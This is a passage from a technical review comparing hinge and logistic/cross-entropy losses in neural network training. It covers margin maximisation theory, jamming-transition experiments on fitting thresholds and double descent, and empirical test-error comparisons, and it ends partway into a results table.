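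The result depends heavily on the initial weights. It still holds with added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is at most a small constant divided by d. But if the initial weights are purely Gaussian, flipping different bits changes w·x by different amounts, so w·x no longer reveals the parity. Here the paper proves that noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss, -y f(x), stays exponentially close to random guessing unless the number of neurons or steps is exponential in d.

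That impossibility proof doesn't extend to the hinge loss, for which there are only experiments. With 50-bit inputs and a network with three hidden layers, test accuracy fell as the noise in the initial weights increased, and drawing those weights from {-2, -1, 1, 2} also prevented learning. At the smaller noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, the network learned something with 50 bits, but not with larger inputs.

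The limit on updates again depends on the flat part of the hinge loss, but learning the full parity does not. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the correlation loss, which is the unhinged loss without its constant, also learns the full parity from ±1 weights when the inputs are uniformly random and only the output weights change. One step on the whole distribution is then enough.

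### Learning speed in a simplified model

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives exact formulas for how the scores change during training, whereas bounds on the number of updates only limit how long training can take. The formulas require strong assumptions: each class consists of a single input repeated many times, the two classes activate different neurons, and the learning rate is infinitely small.

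Each class then has its own neuron, and its score u is the product of the neuron's output z and its output weight a. A larger a makes z grow faster, and a larger z makes a grow faster. If the two start in balance, the score of the positive class follows

- hinge loss: u' = cu until u reaches 1, then u' = 0
- logistic loss: u' = cu/(1 + exp(u))

where u' is the rate of change and c is twice the length of the input times the share of the data in that class. Under the hinge loss, the score grows exponentially until it reaches 1 and then stops. Under the logistic loss, the growth slows down as the score rises, and eventually the score increases roughly like the logarithm of time. With c = 1 and a starting score of 0.01, the times are:

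| Score reached | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | never | 50 |
| 10 | never | 2,500 |

Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the hinge loss solves the classification task much faster than the logistic loss, but they compare the time needed to reach a given level of confidence. In these formulas the score has the correct sign from the start, so the classification error is zero throughout under both losses. The two losses also define confidence differently: the target is a score of 1 for the hinge loss, while for the logistic loss it is a probability of 1, which requires an infinite score.

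Much of the difference in the time taken to reach a score of 1 comes from scale. Near a score of 0, the logistic loss is half as steep as the hinge loss, and doubling the learning rate for the logistic loss cuts its time from 10.5 to 5.3, close to the hinge loss's 4.6. The exponential growth requires only a constant slope, not a corner. The smooth linear-core loss described earlier has a slope of -1 for all score margins between -1 and 1, so in this model the score would reach 1 at the same time as under the hinge loss and then continue to rise.

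## Whether training enlarges the margin

A support vector machine maximises the margin on separable data because it penalises large weights as well as minimising the hinge loss. Without that penalty, gradient descent on the hinge loss stops as soon as every score margin reaches 1, and the size of the margin then depends on the initial weights and the path training took.

For a linear score w·x, the margin in this claim is the geometric margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. It equals the smallest score margin divided by ‖w‖.

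### With a penalty on the weights

If a unit vector u classifies every training example correctly with geometric margin γ, the weight vector cu has a smallest score margin of cγ, so its hinge loss is zero once c is at least 1/γ. The shortest weight vector in this direction with zero hinge loss has length 1/γ. Therefore, among all weight vectors with zero hinge loss, the shortest one, called the hard-margin solution, has the largest geometric margin.

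A support vector machine minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss. Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019) recount in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* that separable data always have a threshold λ' such that the minimiser is exactly the hard-margin solution for every λ up to λ'. A larger λ can shorten w so much that some score margins fall below 1.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both labelled +1. The hard-margin solution is w = (1, 0.5), with a geometric margin of 0.894. Minimising the regularised hinge loss gives this solution when the regularisation strength λ is positive and no greater than the threshold λ' = 0.5. With λ = 1, the minimiser is (0.5, 0.5), and its geometric margin is 0.707.

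The logistic loss has no such threshold. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a fixed penalty, the minimiser of the logistic loss is generally not the hard-margin solution. In the example, λ = 0.01 gives a geometric margin of 0.821, and the margin reaches 0.894 only in the limit as λ goes to zero. So the common statement about the hinge loss is correct for linear classifiers with a small fixed penalty, and it distinguishes the hinge loss from the logistic loss.

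### Where training stops without a penalty

Without the penalty, the result of gradient descent on the same two inputs depends on where w starts, even with very small steps. If w starts at (0, 0), it reaches (1, 0.5), which happens to be the hard-margin solution. If w starts at (5, 0), the first input already has a score margin of 5 and contributes no gradient, so training raises only the second weight and stops at (5, 0.5), with a geometric margin of 0.199. The hinge loss is zero at both stopping points.

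The table compares the geometric margins under the two losses. Training time is the sum of the step sizes, and the loss is the total over the two examples.

| Training time | Hinge, from (0, 0) | Hinge, from (5, 0) | Logistic, from (0, 0) | Logistic, from (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.199 | 0.561 | 0.259 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 0.199 | 0.837 | 0.879 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 | 0.199 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
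| 10^6 | 0.894 | 0.199 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 10^12 | 0.894 | 0.199 | 0.885 | 0.885 |

Starting w at zero doesn't guarantee the largest margin either. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), both labelled +1, training on the hinge loss moves w from (0, 0) to (2/3, 1/3), where the second input's score margin reaches 1. After that, w moves in the direction of the first input and stops at (1, 1/3). The geometric margin is then 0.949, whereas w = (1, 0) has a geometric margin of 1.

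But when SGD starts at zero, the hinge loss alone still gives a reasonable margin, though not the largest one. The perceptron argument from the previous section limits both the number of updates and the length of w. If all inputs have length at most 1 and SGD takes steps of size η, combining the two limits gives a final length of at most (2 + η) times that of the hard-margin solution. Every score margin is then at least 1, so the geometric margin is at least 1/(2 + η) of the maximum, or about 48% for η = 0.1. The same calculation works for the leaky-ReLU network of Brutzkus and colleagues. If the initial weights are negligible, the trained network's smallest score margin divided by the length of its first-layer weights is at least α/(2 + η) times the largest linear margin, where α is the leaky slope.

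### Gradient descent on the logistic loss

Because the slope of the logistic loss is never zero, training on separable data never reaches a minimum. With a small enough fixed step size, the loss goes to zero and w grows without limit.

As w grows, the examples closest to the boundary account for more of the gradient. An example with a large score margin m contributes with a weight of about exp(-m). If two examples have score margins of 10 and 12, the first counts about 7 times as much as the second. If w doubles, the score margins become 20 and 24, and the first counts about 55 times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples, the support vectors, contribute noticeably, so w approaches a combination of them with nonnegative coefficients. The hard-margin solution is the only separating direction with this property.

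Soudry and colleagues turn this into a theorem for linear models. For any linearly separable data and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ. The theorem covers smooth decreasing losses whose slope dies away exponentially, which excludes the hinge loss.

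The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the geometric margin and its maximum falls only like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the training time. In the table the gap is 0.018 at time 10^6 and 0.009 at time 10^12. Soudry and colleagues suggest that the margin's slow growth helps explain why further training can improve a classifier whose training error is already zero. They add that the classifier can improve even while its loss on validation data rises. A growing w increases the logistic loss on the remaining mistakes without increasing their number.

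### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies every score by c^L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest score margin divided by the L-th power of the length of the whole weight vector. This denominator differs from the spectral complexity used in the earlier margin bounds.

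Their theorem applies once the total logistic loss on the training set is below log 2, which implies that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. This version replaces the smallest score margin with the score margin at which a single example's loss would equal the total training loss. The difference between the smoothed and original normalised margins vanishes as the weights grow.

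The smoothing is necessary because the actual margin can fall for a while. The table contains an example, since a linear score is homogeneous of order 1. When training starts at (5, 0), the actual margin falls from 0.879 at time 100 to 0.867 at time 10,000, while the smoothed margin rises from 0.801 to 0.846.

Lyu and Li show that maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector with all score margins at least 1, as in the linear case. They prove that any limiting direction of training corresponds to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem. At such a point, the weight vector is a nonnegative linear combination of the score-margin gradients of the examples whose score margin is exactly 1. Roughly speaking, no small change can shorten the weights to first order while keeping all the constraints. This condition guarantees the largest margin for a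 linear classifier, but for a network it is necessary and not sufficient, so the theorem doesn't establish that the margin reaches its maximum.

A network with two hidden neurons can show the difference. Let the score be a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x), and let the inputs be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, -0.8), both labelled +1. Suppose w₁ starts in the direction of the first input and w₂ in the direction of the second, with each output weight equal to the length of its neuron's incoming weights. Each neuron is inactive on the other neuron's input, so only its own input changes its weights, and w₁ and w₂ keep their directions. Under the logistic loss, the normalised margin converges to 0.25. A single neuron pointing along (1, 0) could classify both inputs correctly with a normalised margin of 0.30. The solution at 0.25 is a KKT point, and training from this start never leaves it. Training with the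 hinge loss from a scaled-down version of the same starting weights also stops at 0.25.

Adding a weight penalty doesn't remove this difficulty. As the penalty coefficient λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the penalised hinge loss's global minimiser approaches the largest possible value, because the minimiser's weight norm can't exceed the smallest norm that gives zero hinge loss. Lyu and Li cite a similar result for the logistic loss. But when λ is small, the solution at 0.25 is still a local minimum of the penalised hinge loss, so gradient descent can stay there.

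For ReLU networks, the theorem also assumes infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li prove a version for ordinary gradient descent, but only for networks that depend smoothly on their weights. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST by SGD. The normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, even in networks with biases, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a constant learning rate, the margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10^-800. Few people train for nearly this long, so the limiting direction may be a poor guide to the networks they use.

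The margin that training enlarges also depends on the optimiser. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) study steepest-descent methods, which differ in how they measure the length of a step. They prove that each method increases its own version of the margin once a homogeneous network has fitted the data, and that its limits are again KKT points. The results are less settled for Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that found a bias towards the usual margin, other work that found a bias towards a margin measured by the largest single weight, and a result that Adam can behave differently when it processes the data in batches. A network trained on cross-entropy with Adam may therefore approach a different solution from one trained with gradient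 descent.

### Two ways to repair the hinge loss

Molitor and colleagues reach the hard-margin solution by shrinking the penalty in stages during training. Knowing λ' would make this unnecessary, but it is usually unknown in practice. In the version they recommend, stage s uses a penalty of 1/√(s₀ + s) and (s₀ + s)² gradient steps, where s₀ is a constant. Each stage starts from the average of the weights over the previous stage. The schedule balances two effects, since a strong penalty makes each stage converge faster, while a weak one moves its minimiser closer to the hard-margin solution.

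After k steps in total, the gap in geometric margin is at most of order k^(-1/6+δ), where a large enough s₀ makes δ as small as desired. Halving this bound takes about 64 times as many steps, which is slow but much better than having to square the number of steps. The constant can be large, because it grows like 1/λ'² when the data are barely separable.

Molitor and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial data set with λ' = 0.5, and it converged much faster than gradient descent on the logistic loss with a fixed step size. They call this unsurprising because their method controls the penalty explicitly. With s₀ = 10, the setting that came closest to the hard-margin weights, the penalty starts at 0.316, which is already below the threshold, so the hard-margin solution is the exact minimiser at every stage. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how the schedule performs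 when the initial penalty is too strong, which is the case they designed it for.

Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, keeps the hinge loss from going flat for good. The "complete hinge loss" uses max(0, β - m) with a target β that starts at 0. Whenever this loss reaches zero on all training examples, the method raises β by a fixed amount and continues training. In the earlier example with the start (5, 0), raising β in steps of 1 has the following effect:

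| Target β | Weights | Geometric margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0.5) | 0.199 |
| 3 | (5, 1.5) | 0.575 |
| 5 | (5, 2.5) | 0.894 |
| 10 | (10, 5) | 0.894 |

The first weight stays at 5 until the target reaches that value. After that, both weights grow in the right proportion and the unequal start no longer matters. For linear classifiers on separable data, Lizama proves that the margin gap falls like n/t for n examples and t steps, if the support vectors span the input space and the increases in β are large enough compared with the learning rate.

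These rates are faster than 1/log t, but that figure is for the logistic loss with a fixed step size. The gradient of the logistic loss becomes tiny as the weights grow, and larger steps can compensate. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, reports that Ji and Telgarsky obtained a rate of 1/t for losses with exponential tails by increasing the step size aggressively. The complete hinge loss therefore matches the best rate known for those losses at the time. Dohmatob also proves that, whatever the algorithm, a linear classifier with nearly the largest margin must point in nearly the hard-margin direction. If its margin is within 1% of the maximum, the angle between the two directions is at most about 11.5 degrees.

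### Lizama's experiments with networks

Lizama's theorem doesn't cover networks, so the evidence for them comes from two experiments. Lizama trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST for 200,000 steps, and a 13-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, β could rise before the hinge loss reached exactly zero. The multiclass version of the hinge loss was the Weston-Watkins loss. The middle column shows cross-entropy with gradient normalisation, which keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls.

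| Data | Complete hinge | Cross-entropy, normalised gradients | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.39% | 1.50% | 1.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.86% | 9.86% | 9.16% |

The complete hinge loss has the lowest test error on both data sets, but the results are weak evidence that larger margins were the cause. Each figure is the lowest test error reached during training, so the choice of when to measure depended on the test set. On MNIST, the error is 0.11 percentage points lower than with normalised cross-entropy, a difference of 11 images out of 10,000. The MNIST search also covered 36 combinations of settings for the complete hinge loss, but only 6 learning rates for each version of cross-entropy. All the CIFAR-10 runs used a weight penalty, so they don't test unregularised training.

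Lizama also reports no margins for these networks and no results for the ordinary hinge loss. Without the hinge loss results, we can't tell whether raising β improved on the ordinary loss, as intended. Which of the two cross-entropy columns has the lower test error also depends on the data set. If faster margin growth were the main influence on test error, normalised gradients should have helped on CIFAR-10 as well.

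### Where the solutions lie

Another way to compare losses is by where their solutions lie among all the weight settings that fit the training data. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on random inputs and labels. Each hidden neuron receives its own part of the input. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and applies to very wide networks with many more weights than training examples.

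One study compares minimisers of cross-entropy with solutions drawn at random from all those whose score margins exceed a chosen value κ. The loss that defines the second group counts the examples with a score margin below κ, so it is a step function, unlike the hinge loss. All the weight vectors have the same length, so a larger κ means a larger normalised margin.

Along the shortest path of fixed length between a margin-counting solution and a cross-entropy solution, the training error stays very small, with a slight barrier near the margin-counting end that is noticeable only when κ is very low. The cross-entropy loss is much higher at that end but falls as κ increases. Zambon and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy minimisers lie deep inside the space of solutions. In that region, a direct path between any two solutions has no training errors. Solutions with a large enough margin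 have such a path to every other solution. Typical solutions with no margin requirement don't have one to each other.

This supports the idea that cross-entropy favours robust solutions even when the weights can't grow. However, the study doesn't establish that hinge-trained networks lie further out, because gradient descent selects where it stops, so a hinge-trained network is not a random draw from the solutions above a given margin. The study also can't connect position with test error, because random labels can't be predicted. When the network is only just large enough for gradient descent to fit the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy instead ends on narrow spikes at the edge of the solution space, and direct paths between its solutions cross a barrier.

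### How far the argument favours either loss

In unregularised networks, the maximum-margin argument favours the logistic loss over the hinge loss, contrary to what is commonly said, because the logistic loss tends to keep increasing the normalised margin after the network has fitted the data. But the margin may converge to a value well below the maximum, and with ordinary step sizes most of the growth would take far longer than anyone trains. Training with the hinge loss can stop at a poor margin if the initial weights are large and unlucky, but in the simple models above, starting from small weights guarantees a certain fraction of the maximum margin. Since a larger normalised margin doesn't always go with a lower test error, the margin argument is at most a weak reason to expect cross-entropy to classify better. Many networks are also trained with a weight penalty, and the unregularised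 theorems for the logistic loss don't apply to them.

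## Experiments on the network size needed to fit the data

The theorems on margin growth apply only once a network classifies every training example correctly. In 2018 and 2019, a group of physicists that included Mario Geiger, Stefano Spigler and Matthieu Wyart measured how large a network has to be for training to reach that point. They mostly used the squared hinge loss, which is exactly zero when every example has the required score margin, so a successful run has a definite end.

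### Packed particles and training examples

Grains in a loosely filled container can move aside until none of them overlap. Above a critical density they can't, and the packing becomes rigid. Physicists call this change the jamming transition. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks because the two problems share a formula. Two spheres of radius R whose centres are r apart overlap by Δ = 2R - r, and the energy of the packing is the sum of ½Δ² over all overlapping pairs. A training example with score margin m has a shortfall of Δ = 1 - m, and summing ½Δ² over the examples with a positive shortfall gives the squared hinge loss, apart from a constant factor.

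| Packed particles | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the particles | Weights and biases |
| Pair of particles | Training example |
| Overlap | Shortfall in score margin |
| Energy | Squared hinge loss |
| Density | Training examples per parameter |

Spheres that don't touch exert no force on each other, and an example with a score margin above 1 contributes no gradient. Cross-entropy corresponds to particles that repel each other at any distance. (The study required a margin of 1/2 instead of 1, but rescaling the last layer turns one case into the other.)

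The plain hinge loss also reaches zero, but the theory depends on the curvature of the loss, and the plain hinge is linear wherever it is positive.

### The counting argument

Suppose a network has p parameters, and u training examples still have score margins below 1 when training ends. As p increases towards the threshold p* where fitting succeeds, the loss approaches zero, so these margins approach 1. In the limit, each of the u examples has a margin of exactly 1, which gives one equation in the p parameters. If the equations are independent, they generally have a solution only if u is at most p.

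Stability gives a lower limit on u. At a minimum, the loss can't curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature has two parts:

- The parabola in the loss adds upward curvature along one direction per unsatisfied example. This part is flat in at least p - u directions.
- The score is itself a curved function of the weights. This part curves downwards in some share C₀ of the p directions.

If the dimensions of these two sets of directions add up to more than p, the sets share a direction, and moving along it lowers the loss. A stable minimum therefore requires u to be at least C₀p. For example, if p = 8,000, C₀ = 1/2 and u = 3,000, the first part is flat in at least 5,000 directions and the second curves downwards in 4,000. These add up to at least 9,000, which is more than p, so training can't be stuck there.

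At the transition, the number of unsatisfied examples u lies between C₀p and p, so it grows in proportion to the size of the network. As p increases, u therefore has to drop to zero from at least C₀p rather than shrinking gradually. Since u can't exceed n, a network with more than n/C₀ parameters can't get stuck at a positive loss.

For ReLU networks on random data, Geiger and colleagues argue from a symmetry that C₀ is 1/2. But the kinks of the ReLU can keep the weights at a point where a smooth function would let them move. Accounting for this lowers the limit on u to about 0.25p and gives p* ≤ 4n. For networks with the smooth tanh function, they measured C₀ at about 0.43.

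Only parameters that affect the scores near the training inputs count in the argument. If the biases in one layer are so negative that no signal gets through, the effective number of parameters is 1, however large the network is. The bad local minimum that Brutzkus and colleagues constructed involves a similar failure, since its unsatisfied examples activate no neuron. In the physicists' own networks, nearly all parameters counted. The effective number was lower than the total by only one per hidden ReLU neuron, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

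The argument also assumes that C₀ doesn't shrink towards zero in large networks. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, still call this a conjecture for realistic data and architectures. They can measure C₀ only after training, so the bound can't guarantee in advance that a particular network will fit its data.

### Where fitting fails

The experiments used fully connected networks whose hidden layers all had the same width. The random data were points on a sphere, each assigned one of two labels with equal probability. The researchers began with a network wide enough to fit all the data, then reduced the width at fixed depth until training failed. Most runs with the squared hinge loss took 2 million steps of Adam, each using the whole training set.

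In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) looked closely at the point where a network stops being able to fit its data. They fixed the number of parameters, p, at about 8,000, varied the number of examples, n, and trained for 10 million steps. The number of unsatisfied examples, those that fell short of the required margin, jumped from 0 to about 0.75p when n/p was between 2.8 and 2.9. So a network with 8,000 parameters could fit about 22,000 random labels, but with slightly more examples it left about 6,000 unsatisfied. Of 128 runs with three hidden layers, 37 ended with no unsatisfied examples and 74 with more than 0.4p. They attribute the few runs in between to limited numerical precision and to stopping too early.

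The number of unsatisfied examples (those below the margin) jumped, but the number of misclassified training examples rose smoothly from zero. The two counts can differ because an example with a score margin of 0.3 is unsatisfied but still correctly classified.

The measured 2.8 examples per parameter is far more than the 0.25 that the counting argument guarantees. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of dimension d. For 22,000 examples, that requires more than 44,000 weights, or fewer than 0.5 examples per weight. Classification is an easier task, though, because only the sign and a minimum size of each score matter.

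The researchers also used images of MNIST digits, labeled "even" or "odd", and reduced each image to its 10 principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most. The transition was again sharp, with a jump to about 0.5p. Fitting the digits took significantly fewer parameters than fitting random labels, and the number needed seemed to grow more slowly than n.

For random data, the threshold depended on the total number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of layers. The same held for MNIST with one, three and five hidden layers, especially for large training sets.

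Close to the transition, the loss had many flat directions, as expected from the counting argument. With u at 0.75p, the parabola part of the curvature was zero in a quarter of all directions. For MNIST, it was zero in half of them. Near the required value, score margins followed power laws over about a factor of 100. The density of satisfied examples scaled as the distance from that value to the power -0.2, so it was about 2.5 times as high at a hundredth of the distance. The density of unsatisfied examples scaled as the shortfall to the power 0.3, so it fell towards zero near the required value. In packed particles, such power laws accompany avalanches, in which many contacts change at once. Geiger and colleagues suggest that networks near the transition also learn in bursts, but they didn't test this, and no theory explains the exponents.

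Concurrent work by Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, found a different kind of transition. In most of their two-layer networks, u equaled p and the exponents matched those of packed spheres. Geiger and colleagues' networks behaved more like packed ellipses, for which u is smaller than p. Franz and colleagues trained only the first layer and kept its weight vectors at a fixed length, so the details of the transition depend on the model.

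### Test error near the transition

Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000 to 50,000 MNIST digits and varied the width from 1 to 3,000. As the networks grew, the test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the fitting threshold, and then fell slowly again, a pattern now called double descent. The peak disappeared when they used the lowest test error reached during training, so stopping early would have avoided it. This lowest error is slightly optimistic because it uses the test set to choose when to stop.

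*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) explains the peak by the size of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 has the same effect as requiring a margin of only 0.1. A network just above the threshold p* can fit the data only with a margin that is tiny relative to its typical score, so training has to enlarge the scores until the smallest margin reaches 1. If the attainable relative margin grows in proportion to p - p*, the scores must scale as 1/(p - p*) and would be ten times as large at 1% above the threshold as at 10% above it. The measured scores followed this law until limited training time cut off their growth. Such large scores vary greatly between runs, which makes the decision boundary erratic.

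The slow improvement beyond the threshold has another cause, the randomness of the initial weights. In a layer of width h, random differences between neurons average out to about 1/√h. Since p is proportional to h², the scores fluctuate by about p^(-1/4). Moving the decision boundary slightly away from its best position raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the shift, so the extra error should fall like p^(-1/2). The curve fitted to the results for 10,000 digits, which includes a correction term, gives a test error of 6.6% at 100,000 parameters and 5.9% at a million, with a limit of 5.4%. Fitting the exponent of the extra error to the data gives -0.42 instead of -0.5, so the agreement is only approximate.

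Averaging gives stronger evidence that random initial weights cause the extra error. If they do, averaging the scores of several networks should remove most of it. With 20 networks, the test error was almost the same for all sizes above the threshold. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks trained on the plain hinge loss, the threshold was 24 to 28 channels per layer.

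| CIFAR-10 classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| One network, 40 to 64 channels | about 28% to 33% |
| Average of 20 networks, 40 to 64 channels | 19.3% to 19.5% |
| One network, 1,280 channels | about 22.5% |

Twenty networks with 64 channels made fewer errors than the wide network, which has the same total number of channels but about twenty times as many weights between convolutional layers.

All these curves plot how test error varied with size in networks trained on hinge losses, so they don't show whether the hinge loss gives a lower error than cross-entropy. The same group compared the two losses separately on CIFAR-10 and found similar errors.

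### Why cross-entropy blurs the transition

Networks trained on cross-entropy also have a fitting threshold, and Geiger and colleagues found a similar one for random data. But it is harder to locate because the weights keep growing after the network has fitted the data, and the result depends on when training stops. In short runs with many examples, some errors always remained, so no transition appeared. Every example also contributes to the gradient, so there is no natural count of unsatisfied examples.

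The researchers also expect cross-entropy to blur the peak in the size of the scores at any practical stopping time. Under the squared hinge loss, the final scores are finite above the threshold and grow rapidly as the network size approaches it. Under cross-entropy, the scores would grow without bound at every size above the threshold, but only logarithmically with training time.

Limited training time also affects the squared hinge loss, since training slows near the transition. The 2020 review by Geiger, Petrini and Wyart shows that the threshold depends on both training time and the scale of the initial weights. The peak in test error appeared at every initial scale they tried and disappeared when they averaged 20 networks.

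### Later measurements

Researchers still use the jamming analogy, for example in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026). *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) also supports the finding that structured data are easier to fit. It calculates the threshold exactly for a linear model trained on the hinge loss. The model can fit two examples per weight if all labels are random. If only a small share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a rule, the number of examples it can fit per weight grows like ε^(-1/3) as ε shrinks. Test error again peaks near the threshold.

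The finding on depth has held up less well. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured the largest training set that various networks could fit perfectly, checking that each run had reached a minimum. The number of random labels a network could fit again grew roughly linearly with its parameters, but adding layers increased that number more efficiently than adding width. Convolutional networks fitted more examples per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers, even with random labels. The networks typically fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, whereas those in the physicists' experiments fitted 2.8 examples per parameter, so this ratio is not a universal constant.

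The number of parameters does not always determine how many examples a network can fit. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) analyses two-layer networks trained on pure noise. If the output weights stay at a fixed size, the number of examples that training can fit levels off at a multiple of the input dimension as neurons are added.

For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the closest equivalent is the amount of random data they can memorise. A coin-flip label contains one bit, so the physicists' networks stored about 2.8 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. Depth made little difference. At a width of 128 and full precision, models with one, two, four and eight layers stored 3.65, 3.99,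 3.78 and 3.89 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that capacity grew linearly with parameter count in much smaller transformers, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues observed double descent in language models when the training data began to exceed this capacity. Large language models are usually trained on far more data than that. One of their examples has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model can't fit its training data exactly, so the results for networks above the fitting threshold don't apply to it.

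Many image classifiers fit their training data, but even for images the physicists' experiments differ from ordinary practice. They reduced each MNIST image to 10 numbers because a fully connected network would otherwise reach the transition with only a few neurons per layer. They also avoided regularisation, and they note in their 2020 review that early stopping, weight decay or the noise of SGD stops the scores from diverging at the threshold. Someone training a large regularised classifier may therefore never see the peak in test error.

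## Experiments comparing the hinge loss with cross-entropy

The direct way to compare the two losses is to train the same network on the same data with each one and count the mistakes on new examples. But the error rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the loss. Training starts from random weights, so repeated runs with a single loss give different errors. The measured difference also depends on which examples are in the test set. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, the choice of images alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in the difference between two networks' error rates if they make their mistakes independently, and less if they mostly fail on the same images. In addition, a learning rate that suits one loss may not suit the other.

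Experimenters also use different formulas under the name "hinge loss". Several use a one-vs-rest version, which treats each class as a separate two-class problem. The class's score should be at least 1 if the class is correct and at most -1 if it isn't. Squaring each term makes the ideal score 2p - 1 for a class with probability p, so the most probable class gets the highest score. Without the square, every class with a probability below 1/2 has an ideal score of -1, so the classes all tie if none has a probability of at least 1/2.

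### Early results with the squared hinge

Neural classifiers usually end in a softmax layer, which turns the class scores into probabilities for cross-entropy. Tang (2013), in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines*, replaced this layer with a one-vs-rest linear support vector machine, trained the whole network on the squared hinge loss, and won a competition on recognising facial expressions. The test errors were:

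| Data | Cross-entropy | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions, average of 8 splits | 32.4% | 31.1% |
| Facial expressions, final competition test | 29.9% | 28.8% |
| MNIST | 0.99% | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 11.9% |

The MNIST difference is 12 images out of 10,000, which could be due to chance. So could the difference in the final competition test, which had only 3,589 faces. The average over eight splits is better evidence for the squared hinge, and the CIFAR-10 difference of 210 images is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Tang selected the learning rate and the penalties separately for each CIFAR-10 model on validation data, but doesn't report how many settings were tried for each. Both networks also had higher error than the best published result of the time, about 9.5%, so better tuning might have changed the comparison.

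Tang then asked whether the squared hinge was a better objective or merely easier to minimise. When a softmax network started from the weights of the 11.9% network and was trained on cross-entropy, its error rose back towards 14%. This suggests that cross-entropy training hadn't simply failed to find the better weights. Tang calls this limited evidence, which seems right, as it comes from one network on one data set.

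*On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (Janocha and Czarnecki, 2017) compared twelve losses, using networks with up to five hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks with hidden layers trained fastest with the squared and cubed hinge losses, and the hinge family generally gave the best test accuracy. However, the MNIST experiments used the same small learning rate, 0.00003, and the same 100,000 steps for every loss. A loss that gives faster training at that rate will look more accurate at the end, even if another would catch up with a different rate or more steps. The paper presents its results as learning curves and doesn't state the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap would remain if the experiments were repeated.

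### Comparisons that end close to a tie

Kim and colleagues trained two-class networks on 100 random training sets at each of three sizes. They chose pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart: 5 and 7 in MNIST, 4 and 9 in SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. The MNIST network was fully connected with five hidden layers, and the other two were convolutional. They trained every network with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001.

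Their results table has the heading "test errors" but lists accuracies, since the numbers rise towards 1 with more data. The column marked as standard errors must contain standard deviations. One entry is 0.0698, and if that were the standard error of 100 runs, the runs would have a standard deviation of 0.698, but accuracies between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. On this reading, the differences and their standard errors, in percentage points, are:

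| Data | Images per class | Hinge accuracy | Logistic accuracy | Hinge minus logistic | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
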